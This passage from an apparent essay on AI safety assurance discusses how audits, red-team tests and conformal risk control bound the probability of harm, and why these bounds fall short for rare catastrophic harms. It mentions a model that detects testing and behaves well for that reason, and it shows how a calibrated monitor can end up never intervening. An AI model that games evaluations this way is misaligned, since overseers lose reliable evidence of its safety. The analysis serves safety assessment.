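| How people respond to questions and alarms | Response times and mistakes on planted test cases |

Live audits can strengthen the claim over time. If reviewers check 1,000 random episodes a day and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm is 0.3% after one day and 0.01% after 30 days, as long as nothing has changed. The company could start with a small service and expand it as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly suggest that a system might have less stringent requirements early in its operational life. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which no one should justify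 with technical evidence that can't support it.

### Do such bounds reach severe risks?

Bellotti and Zhao (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that well-calibrated uncertainty is valuable for trustworthy AI, and that conformal prediction can also help with AI governance and with finding and reducing bias. None of these uses requires limiting the probability of harm to one in a million.

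Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends clean test results in general against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a harm occurs in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing none in 299 prompts is below 5%. Kaur also finds that, for distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one observed harm.

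The same calculation gives a much less encouraging result for rare harms. If the higher of the two rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a harmful answer can't halve the odds that the model has that rate. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout for that reason, its harmless answers all have the same cause, so more prompts add little evidence.

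*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives sceptics another argument. In its main test, the procedure gave no assurances at all, although the target was to certify at least 80% of the clean cases. It therefore gave no false assurances and met the requirement of at most 5%, just as a claim filter that deletes the whole text makes no errors.

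Littlewood and Strigini say that a probabilistic argument should reveal when the grounds for confidence are limited. They therefore reject two common reactions to these limits. Some engineers refuse to put probabilities on design faults, and others argue that regulators shouldn't ask for a demonstration of very low failure rates because it is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set one numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system allow much stronger evidence than an air traffic control network.

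An agent with access to email, files and the internet is much closer to the air traffic control network. The calibration data may contain no examples of its most severe harms. If no calibration episode ends in harm, every threshold has zero observed harm, so conformal risk control selects the most permissive one and the monitor never intervenes. The resulting limit of 1/(n+1) on the probability of harm depends only on n, the number of harm-free episodes.
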